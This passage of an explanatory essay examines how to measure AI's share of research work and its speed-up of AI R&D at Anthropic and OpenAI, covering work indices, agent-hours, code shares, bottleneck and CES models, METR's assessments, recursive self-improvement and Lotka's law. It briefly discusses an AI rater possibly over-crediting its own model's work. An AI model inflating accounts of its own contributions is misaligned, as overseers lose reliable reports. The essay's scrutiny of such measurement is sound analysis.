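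The percentage also depends on how the index weights each task. Suppose a team completes 100 tasks in a week. Claude leads 26 of them, all bug fixes that would take a person half an hour each, while the other 74 would take four hours each. Claude leads 26% of the tasks but only 4% of the work measured in hours. If the 26 tasks were the long ones, the share by hours would be well above 26%.

Even with perfect weights, a figure that counts only work above a threshold can exaggerate change. AL4 begins roughly where AI completes most of a task. If AI's share rose from 45% to 55% on a quarter of the company's work, the index could jump from zero to 25%, while AI's share of all the company's work rose by only 2.5 percentage points. The real change in 2026 was probably much bigger than 2.5 points, given how fast the use of agents grew at OpenAI in the same months. Still, the index's rise from under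 1% in February to 26% in August doesn't mean that AI did 26 times as much work.

The finding that nothing reached AL5 depends partly on how demanding the definition is. Epoch AI's top level covers a single task done with "little or no human involvement". In Mint's account of Anthropic's version, an AL5 system would identify a problem, decide what to do, develop and test a solution, and deploy it without people. A system that repairs training runs overnight might therefore reach the top of Epoch's scale but not AL5.

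### When AI rates its own work

One objection to the index is that Anthropic's models rated work that Anthropic's models had helped to do. A rater might give Claude too much credit because it favours text like its own. It might also misjudge the work because the records are incomplete. They can overstate Claude's share when an engineer rejects three bad plans without writing anything down and an agent then carries out the fourth and leaves pages of notes. They can also understate it, as when somebody posts "fixed it" in Slack without mentioning that Claude wrote the fix.

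A constant tendency to over-credit Claude can't explain much of the 26%, provided that the same model rated both months with the same instructions. If the rater wrongly put 10% of all lower-level work at AL4, a true share of 18% would appear as 26%, but the February figure would then have been at least 10%, and it was less than 1%. An error that grew along with the use of agents could explain more. As more work comes close to the line between AL3 and AL4, a rater that over-credits Claude could wrongly place more of it at AL4.

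A fairly small study could check this. If independent researchers rated 200 randomly chosen pieces of work without seeing Claude's ratings, and put 26% of them at AL4, the margin of error would be about six percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish 26% from 10%, but not from 22%. The researchers would need access to confidential records and would have to interview some staff to learn about work that never reached Slack.

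Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges both the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. As its main remedy, the company plans to embed evaluators from several independent organisations, give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, and have them monitor metrics like this one.

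An early test of outside access came in November 2026 with *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The assessment concerns how much AI speeds up the company's research, not how much of the work AI does. METR saw a good deal of confidential evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but readers can't examine most of the evidence for them. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so access didn't settle everything for METR.

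An index built from work records, though flawed, is better than asking staff how much AI helps them. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a survey about model use. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and concluded that the survey results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions, and noted that it had found in earlier research that calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get.

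### OpenAI's agent-workdays

OpenAI measured hours in the figures it published eleven days before Anthropic's. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, their total running time was less than the human total.

If agents run for 3.1 workdays for every human workday, the formula for share of work gives AI 76%. This treats an hour of an agent's running time as equal to an hour of a person's work, but there is no reason to expect the two to be equal. An agent may write a script in five minutes that would take a person an afternoon, or spend three hours retrying a command that can't succeed. A researcher may run four agents on the same problem and keep one answer. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* adds that the total includes subagents,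 which an agent launches to do parts of its task, though OpenAI's post mentions them only in connection with the number of agents running at once. If the total does include subagents, an agent can add to it by dividing one job among several of them without getting any more done.

OpenAI also defines "researcher" broadly, as any member of its research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. A team with many managers could have few agent-hours per person even if its scientists had handed over most of their coding to AI.

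OpenAI also looked at whether agents succeeded, again using an AI system as the judge. OpenAI grouped tasks by how long a person would need to do them and left out those with unclear outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026, but a person intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group. OpenAI says it has now built an automated "research intern", which is a claim about matching a human intern rather than about the share of work AI carries out.

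The intervention figure is compatible with a lot of AI-led work, since a person at AL4 also corrects the system's course. Interventions can range from a reminder to use a different folder to the insight that saved the experiment. The figure also leaves out failed tasks, some of which may have failed because nobody intervened. Even when an agent completed a task without help, a researcher had first decided it was worth doing.

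OpenAI sorted the agents' output by type of work, using Epoch AI's categories, and measured each category in tokens. In January, the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and the monitoring of runs, but high-level planning was still a very small fraction of the output.

Tokens are a poor measure of planning, however, because important decisions can be very short. If a laboratory's agents made every strategic decision and explained each in a 1,000-token memo, 50 decisions a day would produce 50,000 tokens of planning. If the agents also wrote 500 million tokens of code and logs a day, planning would be 0.01% of their output, even though no human was in charge. OpenAI's laboratory isn't like this, but the evidence for that comes from a separate statement by the company rather than from token counts. It says people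 still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale or pause a system.

Some of the most persuasive evidence in the post is a drop in researchers' requests for help from colleagues, which doesn't depend on classifying anything. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions entirely. Posts to a main internal technical support channel also fell, and OpenAI doesn't know of any other human-run channel that picked up the questions. The simplest explanation is that agents have taken over work that colleagues used to do. This doesn't show what share of all research has moved to agents, but the work was clearly real, because people had been spending their time on it.

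### Why the measures disagree

Lines of code are the oldest of these measures and give the highest numbers. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its shared codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The Decoder also reports a figure of over 90%, which includes scripts and experimental code that never reach the shared codebase. Such code is often disposable, and people have less reason to write it by hand.

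An 80% share of code in May is consistent with a 26% share of AI-led work in August. Writing code is only one part of research, and an engineer may closely direct every function that Claude writes, which is AL3. Counting lines of code also leaves out the work of reviewing them. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become Anthropic's bottleneck. As AI writes more code, people spend more of their time on review, so they may be working as hard as before even as their share of the code approaches zero.

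The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of two laboratories. In a hypothetical example, North and South each have 100 researchers who work eight hours a day. North uses slow agents, which lead long coding jobs. South uses fast agents, which lead many small tasks, but its engineers closely direct all the major coding.

| Measure | North | South | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-workdays per human workday | 3 | 1 | North |
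| Tokens per day | 480 million | 640 million | South |
| AI's share of merged code | 90% | 60% | North |
| Share of 60 listed tasks that AI leads | 10% | 30% | South |
| Same share, weighted by the hours a person would need | 40% | 25% | North |

North's agents run for a combined 2,400 hours a day at 200,000 tokens an hour, and South's run for 800 hours at 800,000 tokens an hour. North's agents lead six of the 60 tasks, including the big coding jobs that would take 40% of a human team's time. South's agents lead 18, most of them quick. Each laboratory could therefore publish accurate figures that put it ahead.

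Measuring AI's share by spending would give yet another ranking. By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of computing a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Assuming a researcher costs the company $2,000 a day, AI accounts for at least 23% of the combined cost for the median user and 78% for someone at the $7,000 mark. Both percentages would fall if token prices halved, even if everyone's work stayed the same.

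The published figures for OpenAI and Anthropic are also hard to compare. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. If they ran around the clock, that would be 90,000 eight-hour workdays a day. With 3,000 researchers and engineers, again an assumed number, Anthropic would have 30 agent-workdays per human workday, nearly ten times OpenAI's figure. The gap could reflect more automation, or just a difference in how the companies count working agents. For example, one might include an agent that waits overnight for an experiment to finish, while the other might not.

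The best available comparison would use one list of tasks, weight each task by the hours a skilled person would need, and have the same independent raters judge a random sample of work from each company. It would also need rules for counting work that people would not have done without AI. If agents run 500 experiments where people would have run 20, it is debatable whether the other 480 count as research work or are just a result of searching less carefully. Counting all 480 gives AI a larger share than counting only those a person would have thought worth running.

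### Scientists outside the AI companies

Other sciences have no comparable internal records, so the evidence comes mostly from studies of who uses AI. Anthropic surveyed 1,260 social scientists in February and March 2026 and found that 81% had tried chatbots in their research, particularly for writing code and editing prose, but only 20% had adopted coding agents, which write and run analysis code on their own.

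These are percentages of people, so AI's share of the work could be far smaller. If the 20% who use agents hand over half of their work, and everyone works equal hours, agents do 10% of the total. Someone who once asked a chatbot to fix a paragraph is included in the 81% but may have handed over almost no work. The survey is also old by 2026 standards, since it closed before agents at OpenAI overtook human researchers in running time.

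OpenAI's November 2026 study of ChatGPT use among 1,819 academic scientists can't establish the share of research work that AI carries out either. It uses a selected sample, and OpenAI, which sells ChatGPT, wrote it. Even a perfect record of what scientists ask a chatbot would leave out the hours they work without it.

Those hours matter most in laboratory science. Suppose the chemist with the failing catalyst works 40 hours a week: three designing trials, 30 setting up, running and repeating them, five analysing the measurements and two writing. If AI takes over the design, the analysis and the writing, it does three of the six steps of research described earlier, but those steps take up only a quarter of her hours. A colleague who studies catalysts by computer simulation could also have AI run his experiments. The same model might then do 90% of his work, because none of it involves handling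 a reactor.

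## How much faster research goes because of AI

Speed-up is the pace of research with AI divided by the pace the same research would have had without it. Researchers can observe the pace with AI but have to estimate the pace without it, and most disputes about speed-up are about that estimate.

Comparing a laboratory's output with the previous year's can misstate the effect of AI, because other things change too. Suppose a laboratory gets twice as many results in 2026 as in 2025, but the staff and computers it added would have raised output by half even without AI. Its speed-up from AI is then 2 / 1.5, or about 1.3. The speed-up also depends on the baseline. If AI made the laboratory 1.2 times as fast in 2025 and 1.8 times as fast in 2026, the 2026 speed-up is 1.8 compared with having no AI, but 1.5 compared with keeping the 2025 models.

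The speed-up also depends on whose pace one measures. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025) distinguishes the model, the researcher, the laboratory and the economy, and argues that a model's ability to do research on its own is weak evidence of how quickly a laboratory is accelerating. Software that turns rough instructions into code, fixes failed runs and points out odd data can make a researcher much faster even if it could never finish a project by itself.

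### The bottleneck formula

Suppose AI speeds up some of the tasks in a project and leaves the others alone. Let s be the fraction of the original working time that the affected tasks took, and k the factor by which AI speeds them up. The unaffected tasks still take 1 − s of the original time and the affected ones now take s/k, so

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Suppose a project would take 100 days without AI. If AI affects 26% of the work (s = 0.26) and does it instantly (an unlimited k), the project still takes 74 days, a speed-up of 1.35. If AI affects 90% of the work (s = 0.9) and makes it 10 times faster (k = 10), that work takes 9 days and the rest takes 10, for a total of 19 days and a speed-up of about 5.3. Even if AI did its 90% instantly, the speed-up would be only 10, because the other 10 days of work would remain.

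Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic's index of AI-led work is also 0.26, but it doesn't measure a share of working time, so 1.35 is not an upper limit on Anthropic's speed-up. The formula fits the chemist with the failing catalyst better. The design, analysis and writing that AI could take over fill a quarter of her working hours, so AI that did them instantly would make her at most 1.33 times as fast.

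The formula assumes that tasks happen one after another. If half of a team spends six weeks coding while the other half spends five weeks collecting data, the project takes six weeks. Instant coding would shorten it only to five, a speed-up of 1.2. Putting the coders' share of the labour, 6/11, into the formula would give 2.2 instead.

The shares also have to refer to the time before AI. In the 19-day project, the tasks that AI helps with now take 47% of the time. Entering 0.47 with the same k would give a speed-up of 1.7 instead of 5.3. If people need another ten days to check the AI's work, the project takes 29 days and the speed-up is 3.4.

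### When people change what they work on

The assumption most likely to fail is that the mix of tasks stays the same. Suppose a researcher spends half of an eight-hour day on code, and AI makes her eight times faster at it. If she keeps the same mix of work, the formula gives a speed-up of 1.8. But because code now takes less time to write, she will probably write more of it, perhaps to run a second version of each experiment. If she still codes for four hours, she produces code that would once have taken 32 hours, plus four hours of other work. She could claim to do 36 hours' work in eight, or 4.5 times as much as before.

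That claim is too generous, because without AI she wouldn't have thought the extra code was worth 28 hours of work. If she divides her time sensibly, her real gain is between 1.8-fold and 4.5-fold, depending on how useful the extra code is.

In an extreme example from Anthropic, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes in April 2026, reducing one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they don't amount to four years of progress in a month, because Anthropic probably wouldn't have paid anyone to spend four years on them.

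### From eight times the code to a researcher's output

According to the same June 2026 essay, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In March 2026 it also polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that they produced around four times as much with the model Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, which excludes cases like the 800 fixes. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

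In April, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Mythos Preview (the safety report that accompanies a model) that the speedup in its AI progress due to AI was "well short of" a sustained doubling.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out what eight times the code implies for a researcher's total output. He defines a researcher speed-up of X as AI being as useful as having every researcher do everything X times faster. His simplest model is the Cobb-Douglas function, a standard tool in economics:

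output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. If they produce eight times as much code and their other work stays the same, output grows by a factor of 8^β. Kwa sets β at one half, roughly the median of the values that people he asked considered reasonable, so output grows by a factor of √8, or about 2.83.

Cobb-Douglas fixes how easily code can replace other work. A more general function, CES, lets this vary through a number σ, the elasticity of substitution. At σ = 0, research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, and the model reduces to the bottleneck formula. At high values, more code can make up for less of everything else. For each σ, Kwa calculated what would have to be true for code output to rise eightfold.

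| σ | Speed-up in coding itself | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No value is high enough | None | None |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The speed-up for researchers hardly depends on how well code can replace other research work. If code is a poor replacement, researchers shift their hours away from coding, so they produce eight times as much code only if AI makes coding enormously faster, which also frees a lot of time for other work. If code is a good replacement, they spend most of the day coding and need a smaller coding speed-up to produce that much.

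If researchers kept the same mix of work, even instant coding could only double the amount of code, because they could at most double the other half of their work. An eightfold rise therefore means that Anthropic's staff have changed their mix, so the bottleneck formula, which assumes fixed tasks, doesn't describe them.

The estimate is much more sensitive to β, and Kwa acknowledges that a more thorough analysis should vary it. A β of 0.3 gives a speed-up of 1.9 and a β of 0.7 gives 4.3. The speed-up exceeds 2 only if coding took more than a third of researchers' time before AI.

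A line of code in 2026 may also be worth less than a line in 2024. If AI speeds up routine code more than high-stakes code, Kwa's estimate drops to between 2.33 and 2.66. AI code may also be wordier. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, ten open-source developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Dividing the increase in code by Kwa's rough central value of 1.83 leaves 4.4 times the code and a researcher speed-up of about 1.8 to 2.1. Some code is also barely useful, since Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to build things they would never have written by hand, such as a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks.

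Kwa estimates that AI speeds up researchers by a factor of about 2.5, and considers a figure below 2 unlikely. He counts only AI's help with code, so help with other work would raise the total. Others at METR disagree. Nate Rush accepts that a speed-up of 2 is plausible, but thinks Kwa draws too much from a single metric. Rush reckons that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5 times. Kwa's formula then gives a researcher speed-up of about 1.6. Rush also has doubts about which employees the average covers.

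Rush's objection is hard to answer without Anthropic's internal data on code quality. Until the company publishes some of that data, the eightfold figure is compatible with any researcher speed-up from about 1.6 to 2.8, even if β is one half.

### From a researcher to a company

A company doesn't speed up as much as its researchers do, because AI research also needs computing power for experiments. Kwa borrows a rough rule from Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher:

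speed-up of AI R&D = (researcher speed-up)^0.55 × (growth in computing power)^0.45

If computing power stays the same, making researchers 2.83 times as productive makes AI R&D 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the pace requires making them about 3.5 times as productive. One company could therefore truthfully report, for the same quarter, eight times the code, researchers 2.8 times as productive and progress less than twice as fast. The fourfold gain from the staff poll would make AI R&D 2.1 times as fast, but Anthropic thinks four is too high. This explanation is partly a guess, since Anthropic hasn't published how it estimates the overall pace.

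Anthropic uses a doubling of the rate of progress as a test in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities. The doubling has to last and AI has to cause it, so a single good month doesn't count, nor does extra progress from buying more chips. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 did not cross its threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration". The September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi.

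METR's November assessment of Anthropic gave a higher estimate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, since October 2025, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have grown an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

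If AI caused between half and all of the acceleration, it accounts for a factor of about 1.4 to 1.9. The confidence interval is too wide to show whether Anthropic's test is met. A true value of 1.5 would fail even if AI caused all of the acceleration, while a true value of 2.8 would pass if AI caused about two thirds of it. But AI was already helping a little during METR's baseline period, so the speed-up compared with no AI would be larger. According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic already appears to have crossed the threshold.

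Benchmark scores are an imperfect measure of research progress. METR's estimate concerns "well specified tasks", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, so models may be improving more slowly at work that is hard to specify. A point near the top of the scale may also take a different amount of research than a point lower down. And the result depends on models that the public can't use. thezvi concedes that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace.

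Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own, but that it is "hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the company's research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints his full reply, in which he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

### Asking the staff

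Employees report much larger gains than these estimates imply. The Indian Express reports that in informal polls and interviews METR gathered at Anthropic, people using the company's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Staff had reported half that figure a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

Under Greenblatt's rule, a 12-fold researcher speed-up would make AI R&D 3.9 times as fast, about twice what the benchmarks show. Some of the gap may be real, because the benchmark trend covers a year in which AI's help was growing, while the 12-fold figure describes only the newest model. But people are poor judges of their own speed. In METR's early 2025 trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. They were less used to working with AI than Anthropic's staff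 are now, so Anthropic's staff may not misjudge their speed by the same amount.

METR had already criticised a smaller survey used in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Claude Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of the company's tests of autonomy that they could no longer show its limits. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic therefore relied mainly on the answers of 16 employees when it argued that the model couldn't easily do an entry-level researcher's job. Even if those 16 were a random sample and all answered no, as many as a fifth of their colleagues might have answered yes.

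METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR's more basic criticism was that Anthropic's argument overlooked that AI could speed up AI R&D substantially before automating it completely. METR still agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low.

The March poll had a larger sample, 130 people, and its question sensibly excluded work that nobody would have done without AI. But respondents still had to imagine how they would work without tools they now use every day.

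### Whether the speed-up sustains itself

AI R&D produces tools for doing more AI R&D, so its speed-up might keep growing rather than stay at, say, twice the original pace. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when that would happen. Some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI's abilities to its development, and others only for development without humans, as two of the economists explain in a METR note (2026). They prefer "self-sustaining acceleration", which means that AI is enough to keep progress accelerating even if researchers, computing power and other outside inputs stop growing.

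Their condition is that three quantities multiply to more than 1:

- the return to research, which is how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows faster;
- the response of research effort to AI capability;
- the response of AI capability to better algorithms.

Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research at about 1, because the efficiency of training algorithms and the effort spent on improving them have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, and estimate the index's response to better algorithms at 6.5. The response of research effort to capability must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

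The best available estimate is that productivity rises 9% for each point a model's score increases. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. If productivity has since risen fourfold, as Anthropic's staff reported, the increase is 9% per point, compounded. The economists think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true value is probably below 9%.

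METR calls the calibration "very loose" in its note, and changing one input can reverse the answer. The paper cites estimates of algorithmic progress as high as tenfold a year. If that rate is right and research effort has only tripled each year, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, below the 9% estimate. But effort has probably grown faster than that recently, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

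The 9% figure is also an average over 16 points, and the gain per point has probably been rising. Self-reported productivity doubled between Mythos 5 and Anthropic's newest internal model. If staff exaggerate by the same factor each time, the doubling is real even though the 12-fold figure is inflated. If the two models are also less than about five points apart, the doubling would amount to more than 15% per point. This is only suggestive, because the reports cover people's own work, and research effort also includes computing power.

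An acceleration could also begin and then fade. If training a model involves two kinds of computation and AI can reduce only one of them, the other soon makes up nearly all of the total. The bottleneck formula applies here too, with computation in place of working time. Some components also have little room to improve. For example, code that already gets half of the possible performance out of a chip can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples, because agents have so far found mostly the easy improvements, or low-hanging fruit. A burst of improvements just after a new model arrives may therefore be a poor guide to the pace of improvement over the following year.

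Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration would more likely be limited at first to tasks whose results are easy to check, such as software and mathematics. AI R&D could then advance much faster while messier sciences moved at nearly their old pace.

### What a proper test would need

A randomised trial would directly measure the pace of research without AI by giving AI to some researchers and withholding it from others. But it is hard to find people willing to work without it. According to Kwa, METR was unable to run such a trial because developers so strongly preferred to use AI.

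Withholding only the newest model would be easier than withholding all AI. Suppose a company with 20 teams gives a new model to two more teams, chosen at random, each week for ten weeks. Until the last teams start, some have the model and others don't, so a change that affects everyone, such as a new computing cluster, won't distort the comparison. This staggered design measures only the gain over the previous model, but the gains from successive models multiply. Five successive gains of 15% would about double the pace of research. A series of such trials would also measure the gain in research productivity per point of capability, which is the number Cunningham and colleagues most need.

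The trial would have to follow whole projects, since AI changes which tasks people choose to do. The company would need to settle on a measure of success before the trial began, and that measure couldn't be lines of code. Judges who didn't know which teams had the new model could rate the results for soundness and importance. Each team would also need a fixed computing budget. Otherwise teams with the new model might use more of the shared computing power and slow the others down, which would make AI look more useful than it is.

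Small effects would be hard to detect because research projects vary so much in length. If projects commonly take half or twice as long as expected, a simple trial would need about 50 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.5-fold speed-up, and about 400 for a 1.15-fold speed-up. Comparing each team with its own earlier work would reduce these numbers if its projects were similar.

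To measure how much limited computing power slows research, Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomised amounts of labour and computing power, which they admit would be expensive. Varying the amount of AI labour would cost less, and it would cost even less to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power or both. Their answers would also be guesses, but about budgets they handle every day.

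## Which human researcher is the standard

Parity, unlike a speed-up, depends on which researcher AI is compared with. Many claims of parity refer to "the average researcher", but research output is so unequal that the mean and median researcher are very different.

### Lotka's law

The best-known measurement of this inequality is in *The frequency distribution of scientific productivity* (Lotka, 1926). Lotka counted the papers listed in the index of *Chemical Abstracts* for 1907 to 1916 under each author whose name began with A or B. He left out firms because their papers were the output "not of a single individual, but of an unknown number of persons". That description would also fit an AI system running in many copies. Lotka made a similar count from tables that listed only outstanding contributions to physics up to 1900.

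In both sources, the number of people with n contributions was about 1/n² of the number with one. For every 100 authors with a single paper, there are about 25 with two papers, 11 with three and one with ten. About 60% of all authors have only one paper.

Lotka's law has no upper limit on n, and without a limit the mean is infinite, so a worked example needs a cap. Suppose nobody writes more than 100 papers. Then

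share of authors with n papers = (1/n²) / (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/10,000) ≈ 0.61/n²

mean papers per author = (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100) / (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/10,000) ≈ 5.19/1.63 ≈ 3.2

The median author has one paper, since 61% of authors have exactly one. The table sets the capped law beside Lotka's 6,891 chemists.

| Papers per author | Authors, capped law | Papers, capped law | Authors, Lotka's chemists | Papers, Lotka's chemists |
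|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 19% | 58% | 17% |
| 2 | 15% | 10% | 15% | 9% |
| 3 | 7% | 6% | 7% | 6% |
| 4 to 9 | 11% | 19% | 13% | 21% |
| 10 or more | 6% | 45% | 7% | 46% |

In this example, an AI system that writes one paper matches the median author. One that writes 3.2 papers matches the mean and exceeds the 83% of authors with three or fewer. A press release could describe either system as equal to the average researcher. The mean also rises with the cap on papers per author, from 1.9 with a cap of ten to 4.6 with a cap of 1,000, while the median stays at one.

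Lotka estimated his exponent by fitting a straight line to the data on logarithmic scales, a method now considered unreliable, according to *Lotka's Inverse Square Law of Scientific Productivity* (2016). Smolinsky (2015), in *Discrete power law with exponential cutoff and Lotka's Law*, reanalysed the chemistry data with a better method and got an exponent of 1.97, very close to 2. But he found that a curve that falls faster among the most prolific authors fits significantly better. The pure law predicts that about 42 of the 6,891 chemists would have more than 100 papers, but Lotka's table has only four, so a cap of 100 is fairly realistic.

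The exponent in Lotka's law varies between fields. *Testing Lotka's Law and Pattern of Author Productivity in the Scholarly Publications* (2021) reports an exponent of 2 for the literature on AI, but cites a study of library science that proposed an exponent of 4. With an exponent of 4, 92% of authors would have one paper and the mean would be 1.1 papers per author.

Most fields are much less equal than that. *The Skewness of Scientific Productivity* (Ruiz-Castillo and Costas, 2014) covers articles from 2003 to 2011 in 30 broad fields, with 17.2 million authors, counting each author once per field. Average output differed widely between fields, but the shape of the distribution was very similar.

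Their data also show that the average depends heavily on how joint papers are counted. If every co-author gets full credit for an article, the mean is 2.8 articles per author over the nine years. If co-authors split the credit, the mean is 0.6. An AI system that wrote one article alone in that time would be well below the first average but well above the second. Ruiz-Castillo and Costas also found no correlation between how many articles people wrote and how often each article was cited, so a system could write as many articles as the average researcher but be cited far less.

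### Whether matching the median would matter

The physics tables that Lotka used list only 1,325 contributors to the subject up to 1900. Most physicists of the period presumably don't appear in them, so the median physicist made no outstanding contribution. An AI system that contributed nothing would therefore match the median physicist on this measure.

In the invented field from earlier, ten of the 1,000 sound human results each year were major. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 researchers produced all ten. Adding 1,000 AI workers, each as good as the median researcher, would greatly increase the number of papers. It might not add any major results, because none of the new workers would resemble the 20 researchers who produce them.

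The opposing argument is that nobody would stop at 1,000 AI workers, because they can be cheap, fast and very numerous, however one counts them. *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform* argues that AI systems more capable than an entry-level researcher "could seriously accelerate AI R&D" through speed, low cost and superhuman ability at some narrow tasks.

In Lotka's table, 6,891 chemists wrote 22,939 papers in ten years. The median chemist wrote one, so it would take 22,939 copies of the median chemist to produce the same total in that time. The copies would be cheaper per paper than the real chemists if each cost less than 30% as much as a person.

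That calculation covers only volume. For major results, the argument depends on why most researchers never produce one. Luck may play a large part. If a median researcher has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a major result in any year, 100,000 independent copies would produce about ten a year, as many as the whole invented field. But major results may instead require an ability the median researcher lacks, in which case 100,000 copies would produce almost none.

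We can't tell from publication counts whether a scientist was lucky or able. Lotka warned that the shape of a distribution of such counts is little guide to its causes. The most prolific chemist in his table, Emil Abderhalden, had 346 papers in ten years, about one every ten or eleven days, and Lotka noted that Abderhalden had help. If prolific scientists owe much of their output to their assistants, cheap AI assistants could make ordinary scientists much more productive. Smolinsky suspects that Lotka's law arises from differences in both career length and rate of work, in which case many authors with one paper may have left research early.

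Copies are also less independent than people. If 100,000 researchers come from the same model, they share its training and probably many of its blind spots, so they may all miss the same idea. One could test this by running a system thousands of times on hard problems that have known answers but are new to the system. More copies can partly make up for lower ability if the system keeps solving new problems as the number of attempts grows, but not if it stops improving after the first hundred.

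The limited number of experiments that can be run also limits the value of copies. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* treats fixed computing power as a major obstacle to very rapid AI progress, because it limits how many experiments can run at the same time. If a company can run 1,000 experiments a day and has 100,000 AI researchers, each gets one experiment every 100 days. Choosing the right experiment then matters more, and the best researchers have their greatest advantage over the median in making that choice. Forethought replies that better algorithms have historically made experiments more efficient, so the same computers could run more of them over time.

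The many-copies argument is therefore most convincing where attempts take few resources and are easy to check, as in much of mathematics and software. It is much weaker for the chemist with the failing catalyst, who could get a hundred sensible suggestions but has only one reactor to test them in.

### Other choices about the human side

A comparison with the median also has to specify which researchers the median covers. Lotka counted everyone with a paper in the index, including people who published only once. If only those with at least five papers in the decade count as active professionals, 1,061 of his 6,891 chemists remain. Their median is nine papers and their mean is 13. An AI system with four papers would have more than 80% of all the chemists but fewer than any active professional.

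An AI system can match a researcher on single tasks and still fall short of her over a whole project or career. Suppose a project has 20 steps, and one uncorrected error at any step ruins it. A researcher who gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 82% of such projects. An AI system that is right 95% of the time finishes only 36%, although the two would look almost equal on any single step. Tests on separate tasks also don't measure how a researcher, over a career, learns which problems suit her and builds on her earlier results.

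Whether an AI system outperforms a researcher can depend on whether they are given equal time or equal budgets. Suppose a study takes a researcher ten working days at $2,000 a day, or $20,000, and an AI system can do an equally good one in a day for $50,000. In ten days the AI completes ten studies to the researcher's one, but it can't complete any on a budget of $20,000. A laboratory racing a competitor would care about the comparison on time, while a university department would probably care about the comparison on cost.

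The last choice is which AI tools the human may use. If people can use the newest model, they may eventually do best by giving it the whole task, and the model would then be compared with itself. Greenblatt's *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* avoids this by giving the humans only AI systems publicly available in January 2023. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), part of the AI 2027 scenario, instead measures AI's effect on progress relative to a company that uses no AI from after 2024. A fixed baseline like these becomes more hypothetical every year, as fewer researchers work with such old tools.

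### OpenAI's research intern and automated researcher

In September 2026, OpenAI announced an automated research intern. By its definition, such a system works under human direction and can complete "well-defined research tasks", some of them long enough to occupy a skilled researcher for a few days.

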